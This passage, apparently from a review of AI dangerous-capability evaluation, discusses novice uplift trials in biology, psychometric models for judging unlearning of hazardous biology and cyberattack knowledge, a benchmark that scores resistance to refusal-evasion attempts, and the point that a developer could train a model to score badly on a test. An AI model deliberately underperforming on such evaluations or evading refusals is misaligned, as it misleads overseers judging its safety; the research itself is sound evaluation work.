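Novices also gain much more from models on written and computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 57 novices worked on eight sets of such tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline, though models working alone often did better than novices with models. Ten of the participants did all the multiple-choice and written tasks, alternating between the two conditions, so these results depend on few people.

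Chan and colleagues advise against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different studies, and the two ratios don't measure the same thing. But both studies used models from mid-2025, and only the one with written and computer-based tasks found a large effect. A researcher who treated uplift as the trait and the type of task as the method would conclude that the method strongly affects the results.

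One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and heavier use of models did not predict success in cell culture. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) offered another explanation, based on the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The trial had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right materials for the cloning task, and only 12 of them succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 56 had used a combination that could have worked. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate from 21 percent to 41 percent.

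Much of the failure therefore came before the manual work, at a step a model could have done on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They did not recode the internet group in the same way, so their figures don't give a new estimate of uplift. The 29 may also have been the more able participants. In a related essay, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on lack of laboratory experience as protection.

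Given the trial's results, a high score on a written test is weak evidence that a model can guide a novice through laboratory work. The trial is less informative about low scores. If manual skill was the main obstacle, removing facts from a model would lower the risk by less than the fall in its score suggests. If bad advice was the main obstacle, removing knowledge from a 2026 model could matter more, because it gives better advice than the models in the trial did.

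None of these studies tested an unlearned model. A trial that did would need three groups: internet only, internet with the base model, and internet with the unlearned model. The base model is the positive control, so if it produces no measurable uplift, the trial can't show whether unlearning worked. With 6.6 percent of the control group finishing, detecting a doubling of that rate with 80 percent power would take about 320 people in each group.

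Even a precise measure of uplift does not measure harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would about double. That forecast also depends on their judgement of many other conditions, including access to materials and people's intentions.

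### Item response models

The multitrait-multimethod matrix uses one total score for each test. Item response theory models each question separately. A common version for multiple choice gives the probability of a correct answer as

$$P(\theta)=c+\frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a says how sharply the question separates able from less able models, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. With a at 1 and c at .25, a model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly 62.5 percent of the time. The method puts models and questions on one scale and gives a standard error for each estimate of ability.

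It is least precise where removal claims need it most. A question's contribution to that precision, its Fisher information about θ, is

$$I(\theta)=a^2\,\frac{1-P}{P}\left(\frac{P-c}{1-c}\right)^2$$

In the three-parameter logistic model, a multiple-choice question with discrimination 1 and a guessing parameter c of .25 provides Fisher information of .15 when ability equals difficulty and .0056 when ability is three units lower, about 27 times less. If a test has only hard questions, a model that knows a little will therefore score about the same as one that knows nothing. To distinguish them, an evaluator needs easier questions on the target subject, or questions that require written answers, for which c is close to zero.

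The theory also assumes that a model more likely to get hard questions right is more likely to get easy ones right. Unlearning can violate this assumption, for example if the easy questions contain more of the vocabulary that triggers RMU's disruption. Psychometricians look for such cases with person-fit statistics, which measure how improbable a pattern of answers is given the estimated ability. A poor fit would suggest that the score doesn't mean what it did for the base model.

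### Diagnosing separate skills

Cognitive diagnosis replaces the single ability with a profile of skills. Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, applied it to the unlearning of cyberattack knowledge. They had GPT-4o write about 34,000 questions covering 13 areas of attack, which seven doctoral students checked. A table called the Q-matrix records which skills each question needs. One of their diagnostic models predicts whether model i answers question j correctly as

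$$\hat y_{ij}=\sigma\big(f\big((\boldsymbol\theta_i-\boldsymbol\beta_j)\odot \mathbf Q_j\big)\big)$$

Here **θ**_i holds the model's mastery of each skill, and **β**_j holds the question's difficulty on each skill. Multiplying by the Q-matrix row **Q**_j removes the skills that the question doesn't need. The function f always increases with mastery, and σ turns the result into a probability. Checkpoints saved during unlearning serve as the "students".

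These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B, with accuracy and mastery in percent:

| Model | Attack questions | Average mastery | Ordinary computing | MMLU | Fluency (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62.0 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 5.62 |
| Gradient difference | 16.8 | 21.1 | 30.2 | 59.8 | 3.97 |
| NPO with retain training | 50.1 | 48.0 | 55.3 | 60.0 | 5.18 |
| Gradient ascent with divergence penalty | 56.3 | 53.9 | 52.1 | 55.7 | 1.01 |
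| NPO with divergence penalty | 57.4 | 48.8 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 1.03 |
| RMU | 58.7 | 55.4 | 56.6 | 61.1 | 5.39 |

The divergence penalty keeps the model's predictions on retain text close to those of the base model. The two models trained with it have almost the same accuracy on attack questions, but gradient ascent mainly weakened one skill, while NPO weakened several. After gradient difference, the model kept some proficiency in one area of attack, although its overall score was below the 25 percent expected from guessing. A score that low may mean the model had trouble with the answer format, which would also affect its skill profile.

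The profile's average adds little to plain accuracy because the two correlate at .93. Accuracy on attack questions correlates even more strongly, at .97, with accuracy on ordinary computing. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, two scores for the same trait agreed less than scores for two different traits, even though Lang and colleagues calculated the same-trait scores from the same answers. The useful part of the profile is therefore its scores for separate skills, which help an evaluator find what survived unlearning. Lang and colleagues used them to choose material for a further round of unlearning, which slightly reduced general usefulness.

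### Separating scale from capability

The general factor in benchmark scores may mostly reflect model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns, puts size into the model explicitly:

$$\mathbf c_m=\mathbf w\log n_m+\boldsymbol\varepsilon_m,\qquad \mathbf y_m=L\,\mathbf c_m+\mathbf e_m$$

The capabilities **c** of model m depend partly on its number of parameters n. Its scores **y**, after a logistic transformation, depend on those capabilities and on measurement error **e**.

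On 19 language and reasoning tasks, the average correlation between tasks fell from .64 to .48 once Kearns controlled for size. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the shared variance, while the two largest factors in the new model accounted for 41 and 36 percent. Controlling for size may not explain that change, because a version of the new model with the logistic transformation but without size gave almost the same split. The new model also predicted held-out tasks with a smaller average error (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

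Checkpoints of one base model all have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain differences between them. The approach is more useful for models trained on filtered data, where an evaluator could ask whether a model knows less hazardous biology than its size and other capabilities would predict.

### Knowledge, defence and harm as a profile

A model can be dangerous because of what it knows, how easily users get past its refusals, or how usable its answers are. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures these separately in twelve commercial models on chemical and biological topics. Each model gets a profile with four entries: knowledge, estimated with item response theory; defence, meaning resistance to persistent attempts to get round refusals; the share of harmful requests that end without a compliant answer; and the severity of the answers it does give. The paper doesn't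 add the entries up, because their units differ.

Correlations between knowledge, defence and severity ranged from .33 to .56. Jin and colleagues interpret these as evidence that the three are distinct constructs, but with twelve models even a correlation of .56 has a 95 percent interval from about −.03 to .86. The judge model also gave scores 18 to 24 points higher, out of 100, than three human experts did. It preserved the experts' ranking fairly well, so Jin and colleagues use its scores only to rank models.

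The profile is useful for checking a removal claim because it separates refusal from knowledge. If a developer has only improved a model's refusals, defence should rise and knowledge should stay the same. But the knowledge entry relies on four-option questions, and Jin and colleagues regard scores on these as an upper limit on what a model can recall unaided. That limit may not hold for unlearned models. The framework also assumes an attacker who can only send messages to a hosted model, and it leaves out physical work.

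### Three accounts of validity

Researchers disagree about what would make any of these measures valid. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of validity. All three can be applied to the claim "After RMU, Zephyr-7B no longer has hazardous biology knowledge, because it scores 31.2 percent on WMDP, so its weights are safe to publish."

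Cronbach and Meehl called the set of laws that connect a construct with other constructs and with observations its *nomological network*. Under the network for this construct, a model should relearn slowly if the knowledge is gone. In the study by Łucki and colleagues, five harmless examples restored most of the lost score, so the claim that the knowledge was removed fails unless someone can explain the result in another way.

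Samuel Messick and Michael Kane treat validity as a property of the conclusions and decisions that people base on a score. Kane asks the test user to state and defend each inference. Here the user has to argue from chosen letters to correct answers, from 1,273 questions to the whole subject, from the subject to what a person could do with the model, and from there to releasing the weights. The evidence from reworded questions and further training undermines the second step, and the laboratory trial leaves the third uncertain. The same score might support a more modest decision, such as offering the model through a monitored service.

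Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the score. WMDP may meet this condition for ordinary models, but it does not for a model that picks the same letter whatever it knows. An investigator could test for the causal link with a model whose hidden knowledge engineers can switch on and off, by checking whether the score changes when they do. This account also raises the question of whether "hazardous biology knowledge" is one attribute or just a list of facts.

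Freiesleben prefers the first account because he thinks the causal one assumes too much about what exists inside a model and the argument-based one doesn't explain well enough what a capability is. All three accounts lead to the same verdict on the RMU claim, but they differ over a hosted model that has the knowledge and always refuses. Its low score can be good evidence that customers won't get the answers, which is enough for Kane's argument-based account, but on the causal account the test doesn't measure knowledge. Deciding whether to release a model requires Kane's kind of argument in any case, because even a complete network of relations around "knowledge" wouldn't show how much harm the remaining abilities could do.

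A more basic objection is that this theory should not apply to language models. Psychologists developed it for large populations of people with similar brains. Language models are few and related to one another, and a developer testing its own model can also train it to do well or badly on the test. Skills that correlate in people, such as those that make up verbal ability, may not correlate in a model.

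The objection is sound when applied to carrying results over from one setting to another. Two formats may agree for students but not for models, and a test may not keep its meaning after unlearning. The objection is weaker against the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which doesn't presuppose a humanlike trait. Campbell and Fiske listed the possibility that a trait is not a single thing among their explanations for disagreement between methods, and they applied their criteria to rats as well as people. If tests of hazardous biology don't agree with each other in language models, the investigator has learned that "hazardous biology" isn't one measurable capability.

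A developer could then drop the claim about the trait and say only that the model fails certain tasks, under stated conditions and up to a stated amount of further training. This claim is easier to check, but it gives no assurance about untested tasks.
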